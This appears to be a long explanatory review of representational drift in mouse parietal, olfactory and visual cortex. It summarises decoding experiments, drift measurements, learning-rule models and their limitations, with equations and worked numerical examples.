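Driscoll and colleagues trained linear decoders to distinguish the two trial types on one day and applied them unchanged on later days. The decoders became less accurate as the interval grew but stayed above chance for more than a week, and they performed better with 100 neurons than with 30. The team attributes this lasting accuracy to drift in the null space, where changes in activity don't affect a decoder's output. Most cells gained or lost a preference without reversing it, so much of the change was orthogonal to the direction that separates the two trial types. The team thinks this requires no special mechanism, since random drift in a large population would lie mostly in the null space anyway.

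To test whether a small core of stable neurons was a simpler explanation, the team compared decoders that used the 20 most consistent neurons with decoders that used the 20 least consistent. The consistent neurons were informative mainly at the end of the maze, as the mouse made its turn. The inconsistent neurons carried more information about the trial type through most of the route, and even their frozen decoders did better there over intervals of up to a week. The silencing experiment had its large effect early in the route, so the mice most needed the area when the most stable of the recorded neurons were least informative.

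However, telling left trials from right trials is an easy test for a readout, because the output only has to stay on the correct side of a threshold. A population could lose most of what it encodes about the maze, and a readout could still classify the trials correctly.

### Decoding position, speed and heading

Michael Rule, Adrianna Loback and colleagues, including Driscoll and Harvey, set a harder test with the same recordings in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020). They decoded three quantities that vary continuously: the mouse's position along the maze, its forward speed and the angle of its view. Each decoder had the form

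x̂ = w·z,

where z is the activity of the recorded neurons at one moment, w is a set of fixed weights and x̂ is the estimate. They chose this form because a single downstream neuron that receives a few hundred inputs could compute something similar. When they fitted the weights afresh each day and tested them on held-out data from that day, the average errors were as follows.

| Variable | Error within a day | Error expected by chance |
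|---|---|---|
| Position | 47.2 cm | about 150 cm |
| Forward speed | 9.6 cm/s | about 20–25 cm/s |
| View angle | 13.8° | about 20–30° |

The refitted readout of position is fairly accurate, with an error of about a tenth of the maze's length. The readout of view angle is much less accurate, with an error between about half and two thirds of the chance level.

About ten well-chosen neurons were enough to decode the variables well on any one day, but the most informative neurons changed from day to day. In every mouse, at most 1% of cells stayed in the most informative tenth throughout, and at most 13% stayed in the top half.

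Decoders fitted on one day predicted position less accurately on more distant days, whether earlier or later. Rule, Loback and colleagues plotted this rise in error for two mice, using 136 and 166 neurons, but did not summarise it as a single number. The frozen readout of position therefore degrades over days, which agrees with the turn decoder results, although the turn decoders could tolerate more error.

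### One set of weights for many days

A lasting readout may exist even if a decoder fitted on one day fails on later days. When many neurons carry overlapping information, many sets of weights give almost equally good estimates on a single day. Fitting yields the set that is best for that day, but a slightly less accurate set might keep working for much longer.

Rule, Loback and colleagues looked for such a choice by fitting one decoder to all the days together. They minimised the total squared error

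|x1 − w·z1|² + |x2 − w·z2|² + … + |xD − w·zD|²,

where xd and zd are the true values and the neural activity from day d, and w is the same throughout. They had 7 to 10 sessions from each of four mice, spread over 7 to 15 days, and used the 101 to 146 neurons per mouse that they could follow through every session.

The many-day decoder worked in all four mice. It was slightly but significantly less accurate than decoders refitted each day, and far more accurate than a decoder fitted after shuffling the neurons' identities between sessions. In the mouse the paper describes in most detail, the many-day decoder's position error was within about 3% of 47 centimetres.

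This readout has fixed weights, but the researchers needed data from the later days to choose them, so it is neither frozen nor refitted in the usual sense. The result shows that a lasting set of weights existed, but not whether a brain could have found it on the first day.

In comments published with *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, an anonymous reviewer called the success of a decoder fitted to many days "very nearly a mathematical necessity". Suppose neuron 1 signals position on Monday and is silent on Tuesday, when neuron 2 signals position instead. A decoder fitted on Monday gives neuron 2 no weight, so it fails on Tuesday. A decoder fitted to both days can give each neuron a weight of 1 and succeed on both, even though the code has been completely replaced. Most parietal neurons are silent most of the time, so a many-day decoder might work simply by relying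 on different cells on different days.

In response to a reviewer, the researchers simulated random drift. They used a set of weights to generate an artificial "position" from real activity patterns, and changed the weights at random from day to day. They matched the simulation to the data in how well a decoder worked within a day and how quickly it failed across days. Many-day decoders lost accuracy faster on the simulation than on the real recordings. Contrary to the reviewer's expectation, sparse activity made decoders perform worse on the simulation.

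This is good evidence that the real drift is not an unrestricted random walk. It answers the reviewer less completely, because the simulation used the first day's activity throughout and changed only its relation to position. The reviewer had in mind neurons that fall silent for a day while others replace them, and the simulation did not include this. Simulations that confined the drift to a limited number of directions matched the data better. For three of the four mice, 14 to 26 directions, about a fifth of the number available, reproduced the accuracy of the many-day decoder.

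### How much drift reaches the coding directions

The null-space proposal makes a prediction that researchers can check with numbers. Suppose the activity of n neurons changes by a vector Δ that is equally likely to point in any direction. Its squared length is the sum of n squared components,

|Δ|² = Δ1² + Δ2² + … + Δn²,

and no component is larger than another on average. If the coding directions span k dimensions, one can choose the axes so that the first k lie in the coding space. The expected share of the squared change inside that space is then

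k/n.

With 100 neurons and four coding dimensions, random drift would have 4% of its squared length in the coding space and 96% in the null space. Finding that most drift lies in the null space is therefore weak evidence that anything protects the code. Protection would require the share in the coding space to be below k/n, where k is the number of coding dimensions and n is the number of neurons. If drift were confined entirely to the null space, that share would be zero.

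Rule, Loback and colleagues measured the overlap by computing how the average activity at each point in the maze changed between sessions. They compared this change with the directions in which activity moves as the mouse advances, which are the coding directions for position. Some coding directions are stronger than others, so they weighted the overlap by strength. If k directions are equally strong, the weighted overlap φ² is the share of squared drift in the coding space, and its chance value φ0² is k/n. They rescaled the result as

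ρ = (φ − φ0)/(1 − φ0),

so that random drift has an expected value of 0 and drift exactly along the strongest coding direction has a value of 1.

The measured ρ averaged 0.15 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.24 across mice. Random drift would give a ρ above about 0.07 only 5% of the time, and the overlap was significantly above chance in every mouse. In the example with 100 neurons and four equally strong coding directions, φ0 is 0.2, so a ρ of 0.15 corresponds to a φ of 0.32. About 10% of the squared drift would then lie in the coding space, compared with 4% by chance. The real coding directions are not equally strong, so these percentages only illustrate the size of the effect.

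The strict version of the null-space proposal therefore fails in parietal cortex. Most of the drift probably lies outside the coding space, as it would if it were random, but more of it lies along the coding directions than chance predicts. These data provide no evidence that the brain steers drift away from the directions that encode position.

Real drift overlaps with the coding directions more than random drift does, yet a decoder fitted to many days performs better under real drift. Drift confined to a limited set of directions can produce both results. Random drift would eventually affect every part of the code, but confined drift may repeatedly damage one part while leaving another almost intact, and the decoder can use the intact part.

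The drift overlapped even more with the directions in which activity varies from trial to trial at the same place, with an average ρ of 0.36. The researchers take this as a sign that the mechanisms behind drift are partly systematic. Some of the overlap may instead come from sampling noise. Each session's average is based on a limited number of noisy trials, and the remaining noise would make the difference between two averages point in the same directions as the trial-to-trial variation.

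### How fast the weights would have to change

If no fixed readout is good enough in the long run, the next thing to know is how much adjustment a readout would need. Rule, Loback and colleagues first estimated this without assuming how the adjustment happens. They gave each day its own weights but penalised differences between neighbouring days, minimising

(1 − λ) × (total squared decoding error) + λ × (total squared change in weights).

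At λ = 0, each day has its own best decoder. As λ approaches 1, the weights hardly change and the result approaches the single many-day decoder. At intermediate values, changing the weights by about 12–25% per session was enough to match the accuracy of decoders refitted every day.

This calculation uses all the sessions at once, including the future, which no brain can do. The researchers therefore also tried a rule that works forward in time, the least mean squares rule that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. After each sample of activity it changes the weights by

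Δw = η(x − w·z)z,

where x is the true value, w·z is the estimate and η is a small learning rate. Suppose two neurons have activities of 2 and 1 and both weights are 0.5. The estimate is 1.5. If the true value is 2, the error is 0.5, and with η = 0.1 the weights become 0.6 and 0.55. The estimate rises to 1.75. The more active neuron receives the larger correction, and each connection needs only its own input and the shared error.

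With this rule, weight changes of about 10% per day kept the decoder roughly as accurate as the many-day decoder in all the mice. Without further learning, the initial decoder got steadily worse. This rate is lower than the 12–25% partly because the many-day decoder is less accurate than one refitted daily, and so is easier to match.

To perform as well on simulated random drift as on the real data, the rule had to change the weights by 93% per day. When the researchers limited the change to 10% per day, its error was larger than that of always predicting the average. The modest rate estimated for real neurons therefore depends on the structure in their drift.

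The required change in connection strength also depends on the number of neurons. A cortical neuron typically has at least ten times as many inputs as the decoders had, and with more inputs each connection needs to change less. When the researchers pooled 1,238 neurons from several mice, the required change fell below 4% per day. They therefore regard 10% as a conservative estimate. The pooled figure may be too low, however, because neurons in different animals cannot share fluctuations or drift together. Within one brain, such shared changes would not average out as more neurons are added.

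Real synapses seem able to change this quickly. An earlier review by Rule and colleagues cites evidence that dendritic spines in the hippocampus, the small protrusions that receive most excitatory input, are all replaced within several weeks. But the synapses must also change in the right direction to keep a readout accurate, and fast turnover alone would make it worse. The least mean squares rule gets that direction from a teaching signal that provides the mouse's true position about five times per second.

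A mouse might have something like this teacher, because it can see its surroundings in the virtual maze and gets a reward after each correct choice. Rule and colleagues also suggest, as an idea for future research, that connected brain areas predict each other's activity and use the mismatches as error signals. Some circuit models adjust their weights without a teacher.

How individual neurons drift affects how easily a readout could correct itself. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, simulated a decoder that had the true values only on the first day and afterwards inferred each neuron's tuning from which other neurons were active at the same time. When a few neurons changed abruptly and the rest stayed the same, the decoder could use the stable majority as a reference to identify the ones that had changed. When every neuron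 shifted slightly, the decoder was more likely to confuse drift with noise, and its errors built up faster.

They then looked for sudden jumps in tuning in the recordings from the 2017 experiment and attributed about 74% of the tuning changes to them. This would help a self-correcting readout, but they did not show that any part of the brain uses the jumps this way, and they call their analysis preliminary. Some of the apparent jumps may come from errors in matching cells across days.

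### From a fitted decoder to a brain area

The decoders had access to between 101 and 146 neurons per mouse, all from the upper cortical layers, so they could have missed a stable group of cells elsewhere in the area. Rule, Loback and colleagues do not exclude this, but they doubt it because the recorded cells that had been reliable did not always stay reliable. They expect the code to be completely different within months, though they are extrapolating from decoding tests that covered at most 15 days. Peters and colleagues have since shown that much larger samples are possible, with more than 110,000 neurons from four other regions of the mouse cortex.

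As in the hippocampal decoding tests, the choice of neurons probably made the drift look milder than it was. The many-day decoder used only cells that the team found in every session, which excluded any that fell silent for a day.

Differences in behaviour could have had the opposite effect. Three of the four mice showed no systematic change in the recorded behaviour, but the fourth ran slightly slower over time, and this animal supplied the main example of the learning rule. The statistical models of single neurons included the mouse's running speed and its position in the maze but could not correct for unmeasured behaviour, such as eye movements. A mouse that gradually came to look at different parts of the walls might therefore have appeared to have drifting neurons. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) attributes some drift to changes of this general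 kind. However, Driscoll and colleagues found that activity changed far more with time than it differed between trials with similar and dissimilar behaviour, so running patterns are unlikely to have caused most of the drift.

The largest gap in the evidence is between the decoder and the brain's own readout. Nobody recorded the areas that receive the parietal signal in these mice, so it is unknown whether the real readout changed at all. Micou and O'Leary call for simultaneous recordings from a drifting population and the neurons that read it. It is also uncertain whether any area reads position from these neurons. Silencing the parietal cortex showed that the mice needed it to choose the correct turn, but they could see their position on the screen and may not have needed the parietal cortex to track it. If downstream neurons read only the choice of turn from this area, the weights may need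 to change much less than 10% per day.

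## Olfactory cortex

In parietal cortex, a frozen decoder of the mouse's turn stayed above chance for more than a week. Frozen decoders do worse in the piriform cortex (the primary olfactory cortex), where many neuroscientists had expected a stable code. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) recorded the same piriform neurons for a month. A classifier they trained on the first day was barely better than guessing by the end. The figures below come from this preprint, which preceded the 2021 journal version.

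### Why neuroscientists expected stability

Each sensory neuron in a mouse's nose has one of about 1,000 types of odour receptor. Neurons with the same receptor type send their axons to the same few spots, called glomeruli, in the olfactory bulb, so each odour activates a characteristic pattern of glomeruli. Schoonover and colleagues cite earlier imaging in which these patterns were stable for months. Mitral and tufted cells carry the signal to the piriform cortex, where each odour activates its own scattered group of neurons.

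Many neuroscientists concluded that the active group of neurons signals to the rest of the brain which odour is present. In *Learning and forgetting in primary olfactory cortex*, an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), Schoonover explained that the easiest way to do this is with a response that stays the same for life. Primary visual, auditory and touch areas seemed to work this way, with tuning that varies from day to day around a fixed average.

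Schoonover and his colleague Andrew Fink nevertheless expected some drift because of the wiring. Inputs to the visual cortex are arranged by position in the visual field, so a neuron that loses one synapse will probably gain another with similar tuning. In the piriform cortex, axons from each glomerulus spread without apparent order, so a new synapse may carry signals about quite different odours. A reviewer of the modelling paper *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* cites recent evidence that weakens this premise by showing order in the bulb's projections and in the connections within the piriform cortex.

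### A month of recordings

The researchers cemented a thin probe with 32 recording sites to the skull, because imaging the piriform cortex through a microscope would have required removing the mouse's jaw. They waited at least five weeks for the tissue to settle, then followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Every eight days, each mouse smelled a panel of four or eight odours while performing no task, with each odour presented seven times in four-second pulses. The odours, which included anisole and carvone, were chemically diverse and neither attractive nor repellent.

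Only 2.8% of the neurons kept the same responses to the whole panel. The team measured the change with R², the share of the variation in one day's responses that a straight-line fit to another day's responses predicts. R² fell from 0.94 within a day to 0.52 after eight days, 0.31 after 16, 0.22 after 24 and 0.08 after 32. The fraction of neurons that responded to an odour barely changed, so the cortex was not simply becoming less responsive.

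The team then trained a linear classifier to identify which of eight odours a mouse had smelled (chance was 12.5%), using 41 neurons from each of three mice. When they trained and tested the classifier on the same day, its accuracy declined only modestly over the month, so a refitted readout still worked. When they trained it on one day and tested it on another without refitting, accuracy fell as the interval grew and approached chance after 32 days.

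Some neuroscientists think the brain identifies an odour from the first moments of the response, so the team also tested the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff. A classifier for four odours, using 71 neurons from one mouse, was 74% accurate on the first day. The same classifier was 33% accurate on day 32. Chance accuracy was 25%.

To calculate a rate of drift, the team used the angle θ between an odour's average activity patterns u and v on two days:

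cos θ = u·v / (|u||v|).

Two activity patterns are orthogonal when the angle between them is 90°. The drift rate was the angle between patterns from different days, minus the angle that noise produced within a single day, divided by the number of days. It averaged 1.3° per day. A curve fitted to the angles levelled off at 89.4°, which suggests that almost nothing of the original pattern would survive. But the curve had a time constant of 28.3 days, so the recordings covered only about two thirds of the predicted change, and the rest is extrapolation.

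### Exposure slowed drift, but conditioning did not

Ten mice smelled the same four odours every day for 16 days. Five then continued daily for another 16 days, while the other five smelled them only every eighth day. Both groups also smelled four unfamiliar odours every eighth day.

In a separate experiment, five mice smelled one odour eight times with a foot shock and a second odour eight times without. The next day and 16 days later, they retreated into a tube when they smelled the first odour but not other odours.

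| Odour | Drift in degrees per day (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Familiar, still presented daily | 0.4 (0.2–0.6) |
| Unfamiliar, same mice | 0.9 (0.7–1.2) |
| Familiar, no longer presented daily | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) |
| Unfamiliar, same mice | 1.0 (0.7–1.2) |
| Paired with shock | 1.2 (0.7–1.8) |
| Presented without shock | 0.9 (0.7–1.7) |
| Neutral, same mice | 1.0 (0.8–1.0) |

Daily exposure more than halved the rate of drift, but the benefit disappeared once the exposure stopped. Responses to odours that the mice had already smelled for 16 days then drifted as fast as responses to unfamiliar odours (third row), which helps to rule out the explanation that responses drift because the mice are getting used to a new smell.

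Conditioning made no detectable difference to the rate of drift, but with five mice and wide intervals, the experiment could easily have missed a modest slowing. It also compared a single training session with weeks of daily exposure, so it does not show whether repeated conditioning would stabilise a response.

Schoonover and colleagues propose that the piriform cortex learns quickly and works as a "scratch pad", where each new experience overwrites traces of earlier ones. Schoonover predicted in an interview that mice housed among many odours would show faster drift. In the closest hippocampal experiment, Elyasaf and colleagues found instead that visits to novel places slowed drift in the map of a familiar place.

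### Artefacts and changes in the input

The probe might have lost some neurons and picked up others, which could look like drift. The median correlation between a neuron's spike shapes on the first and last days was 0.97, compared with 0.92 between a neuron and its most similar neighbour. Selection explains part of this agreement, because the team excluded nearly all neurons whose correlation fell below 0.93. But the timing pattern of each neuron's spikes was also stable, and the sorting program did not use that information. Neurons with less consistent spike shapes did not drift more than the others. The difference in drift between familiar and unfamiliar odours is also evidence against probe movement as the explanation.

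The evidence that the input stayed the same is less direct, because the team did not record from the olfactory bulb. They refilled the odour bottles before every session, and they argue that inconsistent delivery or changes in arousal would not produce a cumulative change. That argument doesn't rule out a slow trend, such as mice sniffing less and less over the weeks, although a general trend like this should have affected familiar odours too.

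Findings from the olfactory bulb are mixed. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses over six months. But in *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed recordings from mice that smelled the same odours repeatedly for seven to nine days, and found that the activity patterns of mitral cells had rotated. They think it is unclear how much piriform drift comes from the bulb. If repeated exposure causes the rotation, the rotation is a poor explanation for piriform drift, because that drift was slowest for the odours that mice smelled most often.

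### Could any fixed readout work?

The frozen classifier's failure is direct evidence only against a fixed readout that uses the weights fitted on the first day. Other weights might have lasted longer, as they did in parietal cortex. To look for them, Schoonover and colleagues trained a classifier on trials from days 0, 8, 16 and 24 together and tested it on day 32. If a stable group of neurons carried the information, this classifier should have learned to rely on it and outperformed one trained on day 24 alone. It was slightly less accurate, at 26% compared with 30%.

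This was a harder test than the one in parietal cortex, where the researchers fitted the many-day decoder to data from every day they tested it on. The two results are therefore compatible, and a piriform decoder fitted to all five days might also have worked.

The piriform test was also a weak way to look for stable neurons. It used 23 neurons per mouse in three mice. To keep the comparison fair, the team trained both classifiers on 56 trials, so the multi-day classifier had on average fewer than two trials of each odour from each day, which is very little data for identifying stable neurons. A classifier trained on all 224 available trials would have had a better chance of finding them.

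Representational geometry changed too. For each day, the team calculated how strongly the patterns for every pair of odours correlated, and these tables of correlations became less alike as the interval between days grew (ρ = 0.4, p = 0.023). A readout that only rotated the later patterns back into their old positions would therefore still make errors. Zheng and colleagues found that the relations between odours stayed stable in the bulb, so the loss probably arises after it. The evidence for this loss comes from only three mice and from odours chosen to be unlike one another. Pashkovski, Iurilli and colleagues (2020) studied how piriform activity reflects chemical relationships in *Structure and flexibility in cortical representations of odor space*. According to Schoonover and colleagues, that study found that the relations between very similar odours are shared across animals, so these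 relations may also last longer within one animal.

The small number of neurons is the main reason for caution. Let d₀ be the difference between the average responses to two odours on the first day, and dₜ the same difference later. A readout that uses d₀ as its weights separates the odours by

d₀·dₜ = c|d₀||dₜ|,

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two differences. If each neuron has independent noise of size σ, the noise in the output is σ|d₀|. The separation relative to the noise is then

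c|dₜ|/σ.

When N neurons carry similar amounts of information, |dₜ| grows with √N, so reliability grows with c√N. A readout of 4,100 neurons could be as reliable as a readout of 41 even if its c were ten times smaller. But halving c requires four times as many neurons to keep the same reliability, and if c reaches zero, no number of neurons is enough. Noise shared between neurons would reduce the benefit of a larger population.

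An R² of 0.08 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, so some similarity remained after 32 days. Part of this similarity may come from neurons that respond to almost any odour, which would not help to tell odours apart. The recordings are therefore strong evidence against a fixed readout of a few dozen neurons, but much weaker evidence against a fixed readout of the whole piriform cortex over one month. The argument that no fixed readout could work for a lifetime depends on the extrapolation to nearly 90°.

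### A simulation of learning and drift

Morales, Muñoz and Tu (2024), in *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex*, simulated the bulb and piriform cortex to find out why exposure slows drift. The journal version followed in 2025. In their model, the strength J of each connection changes slowly at random:

dJ/dt = ω(μ − J) + σJξ(t).

The first term pulls the strength back towards an average μ at a rate ω. The second adds random noise ξ, scaled by a constant σ and by J, so strong connections fluctuate more than weak ones. While the network receives an odour, spike-timing-dependent plasticity also changes each connection according to the order in which its two neurons fire.

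The slow fluctuations alone produced drift of 1.3° per day, the same as in the recordings. With the second rule added, odours presented daily drifted at 0.58° per day and unfamiliar ones at 1.1°, close to the 0.4° and 0.9° in mice. The connections fluctuate between presentations, and each new presentation partly reverses the change.

"Learning" in the simulation means repeated exposure without reward or punishment, so the result does not conflict with the finding that conditioning did not slow drift. The simulation also matches the recordings less closely in R² than in drift rate. Its R² was still 0.35 after 32 days, compared with 0.08 in the preprint, possibly because the two teams selected responses differently.

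Matching the rate of drift does not identify its cause. An earlier simulation in *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) produced drift of 1.44° per day from spike-timing-dependent plasticity under background noise, without the slow random fluctuations. The same learning rule reduces drift in the other model. Schoonover's proposed experiment with odour-rich housing could help distinguish the causes, since drift should speed up if overwriting causes it but stay at the same rate if random fluctuations alone do.

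Morales and colleagues also try to explain why experience seems to increase drift in the hippocampus. They suggest that learning moves activity towards a learned pattern over hours, but corrects random changes over days. This explanation fits Khatib and colleagues' short experiment better than Geva and colleagues' experiment, which found that experience changed spatial tuning over days and weeks as well.

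### How a defender of stable coding could reply

One could argue that a stable readout exists but draws on far more neurons than the probe recorded. Supporting this would require recording thousands of piriform neurons in one animal and showing that a fixed readout becomes more accurate as it includes more of them. The recordings would also have to last for months to show whether the similarity between responses to the same odor over time settles above zero. In Morales and colleagues' simulation, neurons driven directly by the olfactory bulb were more stable than those recruited by other piriform neurons, which suggests looking for a stable readout among the directly driven neurons.

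Another area might hold the lasting memory. The bulb also sends signals directly to the anterior olfactory nucleus, the olfactory tubercle, the cortical amygdala and the lateral entorhinal cortex. To support this reply, researchers would have to find stable odour responses in one of these areas while the piriform cortex drifted in the same animal, and show that an old odour memory survives when they silence the piriform cortex. Schiltz, Broux and colleagues (2026), in *Experience shapes the transformation of olfactory representations along the cortico-hippocampal pathway*, recorded single neurons in the piriform cortex and two of the other areas, so the comparison is feasible, but the recordings would have to continue for weeks.

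Some evidence suggests that the piriform cortex contributes to memories of learned fear of odours. Meissner-Bernard, Dembitskaya and colleagues (2019) labelled piriform neurons that were active while mice learned to fear an odour. Silencing these neurons impaired recall, and reactivating them mimicked the effect of the odour.

The third possibility is that downstream neurons keep relearning the code, for which they would need a signal to learn from. The conditioned mice still feared the odour after 16 days in which the experimenters had not presented it, so the odour itself gave little opportunity for relearning. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that the brain could provide the signal by replaying old activity while the animal is not smelling the odour. But relearning may not have been necessary over 16 days, when R² was still 0.31 and a fixed readout of many neurons might still have worked.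 As with the septum, blocking plasticity in the downstream neurons would be a stronger test, but the block would have to last for months.

Labelling neurons during training, as Meissner-Bernard and colleagues did, could also distinguish a fixed reader from one that relearns. Researchers would wait until most of the labelled neurons no longer responded to the odour, then activate them. This should still cause fear if the reader had stayed the same. If the reader had followed the drift, activating the neurons that now respond to the odour should cause fear instead.

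## Visual cortex

Schoonover and Fink expected the visual cortex to drift less than the piriform cortex because its wiring is more orderly. Most long-term recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) supported that view. V1 is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, which are relayed through the thalamus. Many V1 neurons respond best to edges or stripes at one angle, their preferred orientation. Experimenters usually measure this preference with gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes that move across a screen. But gratings look little like anything a mouse normally sees, and responses to film of a real scene were less stable than responses to gratings.

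### Gratings and a film clip

Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, showed both kinds of stimulus to the same mice. They imaged excitatory neurons in V1 of 12 mice about once a week for five to seven weeks. In each session the mice, with their heads held still and no task to perform, saw gratings moving in 12 directions, eight times each, and then a 30-second clip from the film *Touch of Evil*, 30 times. About 29% of the neurons responded reliably to the gratings, 68% to the clip and 20% to both. The main comparison used only the neurons that responded to both, so the result cannot come from comparing different groups of cells.

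Responses to the gratings were stable. Four to six weeks after the first session, 96% of the neurons that had clear orientation tuning in that session preferred the same orientation or a neighbouring one, 30° away. Responses to the clip changed over the weeks. A typical neuron fired at two or three moments in the clip, and some of these responses faded while new ones appeared.

To compare the two, Marks and Goard calculated a drift index for each neuron:

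drift index = (cw − cb) / (cw + cb),

where cw is the correlation between the neuron's responses on different trials of one session, and cb is the correlation between trials from two sessions. The index is 0 if responses are as similar across sessions as within one, and 1 if no similarity survives. A neuron with cw = 0.6 and cb = 0.3 has an index of 0.33. The average index was higher for the clip than for the gratings in every session after the first.

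The difference is easier to see in the individual bursts of response that make up a neuron's activity. Between the first two sessions and the last two, about 73% of the bursts evoked by gratings kept the same strength, compared with 54% of those evoked by the clip. About two thirds of the clip responses that changed became weaker. Strong responses were more stable than weak ones, but at every strength, responses to the clip were less stable than responses to gratings.

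The difference in drift between the two stimuli also varied across the 12 mice. Three showed little or no difference. In three others, the index was higher for the clip from the start, and the gap did not widen. In the remaining six, the gap grew over the weeks, which is the clearest sign of a cumulative change specific to the clip.

Marks and Goard tested several explanations for the difference between the clip and the gratings in smaller groups of mice. The difference remained when they removed the pauses between gratings and cut the clip into two-second pieces with pauses. It also remained in three mice that saw the stimuli only on day 0 and day 42, so repeated viewing was not necessary. In two mice they scrambled the images of the clip, which destroyed recognisable shapes but kept the mixture of coarse and fine detail. The responses drifted as much as before, so the clip's natural content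 probably did not cause the difference.

They favor the explanation that neurons with the same preferred orientation have strong connections with one another, and that firing together keeps those connections strong. Neurons that respond to the same moment of a film clip need not be connected, so nothing keeps their responses stable. In support, they found that correlations between pairs of neurons changed more for the clip than for the gratings in 12 of 13 imaged fields. This is weak support, because neurons that drift independently will become less correlated with their old partners whatever the cause of the drift.

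The drift was also as strong in layer 4, which receives most of the input from the thalamus, as in the layers above and below it, so it must begin at the first stage of cortical processing or earlier.

### Preferred orientation drifts slowly

In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, Bauer, Lewin and colleagues (2024) measured preferred orientation more finely. They imaged six mice on 12 to 15 days over a month. For each neuron, they calculated a weighted average of the orientations it responded to, so a neuron that responded equally to stripes at 30° and 60° had a preferred orientation of 45°. They counted a change between two days as significant only if each day's value lay outside the other day's 95% confidence interval.

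The correlation between preferred orientations was 0.97 for measurements one day apart and 0.80 for measurements 20 days apart. The median neuron's preferred orientation drifted by about 0.3° per day, or 6° in 20 days. This drift is measured as the angle of stripes on a screen, so it is not comparable with the 1.3° per day in the piriform cortex, which is an angle between activity patterns.

The two sets of measurements hardly conflict. At 0.3° per day, a neuron's tuning would shift by about 10° in five weeks, a third of the step between neighbouring gratings in the earlier experiment, so nearly all such neurons would have counted as stable there. Bauer and colleagues describe the drift as low and in line with previous reports of stable tuning. The two studies differ on what keeps the tuning in place. Marks and Goard suggest that connections established early in development could stabilise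 it for life, whereas the later experiment shows that it still depends on what an adult mouse sees.

Bauer and colleagues fitted mice with goggles whose cylindrical lenses let through contours of only one orientation. After 28 days, the preferred orientations of V1 neurons had shifted towards the visible orientation. Neurons whose preferred orientation had disappeared from view did not shift their preference further than others, but most shifted it in the same direction. The team confirmed this by shuffling the data. Exchanging the sizes of the shifts among neurons left the overall shift towards the visible orientation almost unchanged, while exchanging their directions abolished it. The original distribution of preferred orientations largely returned within three weeks of removing the goggles.

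The change under the goggles is not drift in the strict sense, because the visual world changed too. Bauer and colleagues include it because they think the same synaptic processes cause both. In their computer model, each connection of strength w changes by

Δw = ρ(w)(kH + ξ).

H is a Hebbian term, which strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides are active together, and k sets its weight. ξ is random change that occurs without any activity, and ρ(w) makes strong connections change more than weak ones. Under normal vision, H reinforces the existing tuning and slows the drift that ξ causes. With the goggles on, H shifts the tuning towards the visible orientation. Morales and colleagues combined similar mechanisms to explain why responses to familiar odours drift less.

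The model is less convincing about recovery, which was still incomplete after 1,000 simulated days. It also predicts faster drift without the stabilising experience. However, Bauer and colleagues cite an experiment by Jeon and colleagues in which preferred orientations changed less during about eight days of darkness than during the preceding eight days of normal vision. They think the fixed order of the two periods may partly explain this, since responses tend to change most over the first few viewing sessions.

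The direction of the shifts matters more to a frozen readout than their size. If 100 neurons each drift by about 6° in random directions, their average error is about 1°. Shifts in a common direction do not average out, however many neurons the readout includes. Suppose neurons that preferred stripes 40° away from the visible orientation come to prefer stripes 35° away. A readout frozen before the goggles would read stripes 35° away as 40° away. This is a prediction, because neither team fitted a readout of orientation.

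### Firing rates and tuning across the visual system

In *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021) looked for drift in six visual areas using two public datasets from the Allen Brain Observatory. One contains calcium imaging of nearly 60,000 neurons, with three sessions per mouse on different days. The other contains Neuropixels recordings of nearly 100,000 units in 58 mice, with one session each. In both, the mice watched the same film clips many times.

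In every area, population activity at the same moment of a clip became less similar as the time between showings increased, even within a single block lasting minutes. Most of this came from changes in each cell's overall activity, while tuning (the moments at which a cell fired) changed less. The same was true over days. For gratings, firing rates changed but in most areas tuning did not, which agrees with the grating results of Marks and Goard.

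Firing rates drifted even while the screen was blank, so at least part of the change was unrelated to vision. But changes in rate and tuning are hard to separate in a neuron that responds at several moments. Marks and Goard point out that if only one of those responses fades, the neuron's tuning has changed.

Deitch and colleagues decoded which moment of a clip was playing from neural activity. The decoder did worse when the showings used for training and testing were further apart in time. Decoders trained and tested within a single day did not get consistently worse across the three sessions, so a refitted readout still worked.

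Drift did not increase along the visual pathway. V1 was less stable than the lateromedial area, which receives much of its input from V1. If downstream areas simply inherited the drift of their inputs, the lateromedial area should have been at least as unstable. It may be more stable because it averages over many V1 neurons, or adjusts its connections, as the lateral septum may do with input from CA1. The evidence for cumulative change over days is weaker than for change over minutes, because each mouse had only three sessions. In one of the six areas, activity was not significantly less similar between distant sessions than between neighbouring ones.

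### Building and comparing similarity matrices

Deitch and colleagues then examined how the activity patterns within each session related to one another. They divided the clip into short time bins and wrote the population's activity in each bin as a vector. They correlated every pair of vectors to form a similarity matrix, with one row and one column per bin. Two sessions can then be compared by correlating the corresponding entries of their matrices, without matching neurons across sessions.

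For example, three neurons might respond to three moments of a video clip, and later each might take over the responses of another.

| Moment | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Readout r1 − r3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, day 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B, day 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C, day 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | −4 |
| A, later | 0 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| B, later | 0 | 2 | 4 | −4 |
| C, later | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

On day 1, the correlation is 0.5 between A and B, −1 between A and C, and −0.5 between B and C. The later values are the same, so the two similarity matrices have a correlation of 1, but the correlation between the old and new patterns for each moment is −0.5. A readout that computes r1 − r3 gives a positive value for A and B and a negative value for C on day 1, but later it gives the wrong sign for all three. This can happen after any rotation of activity space.

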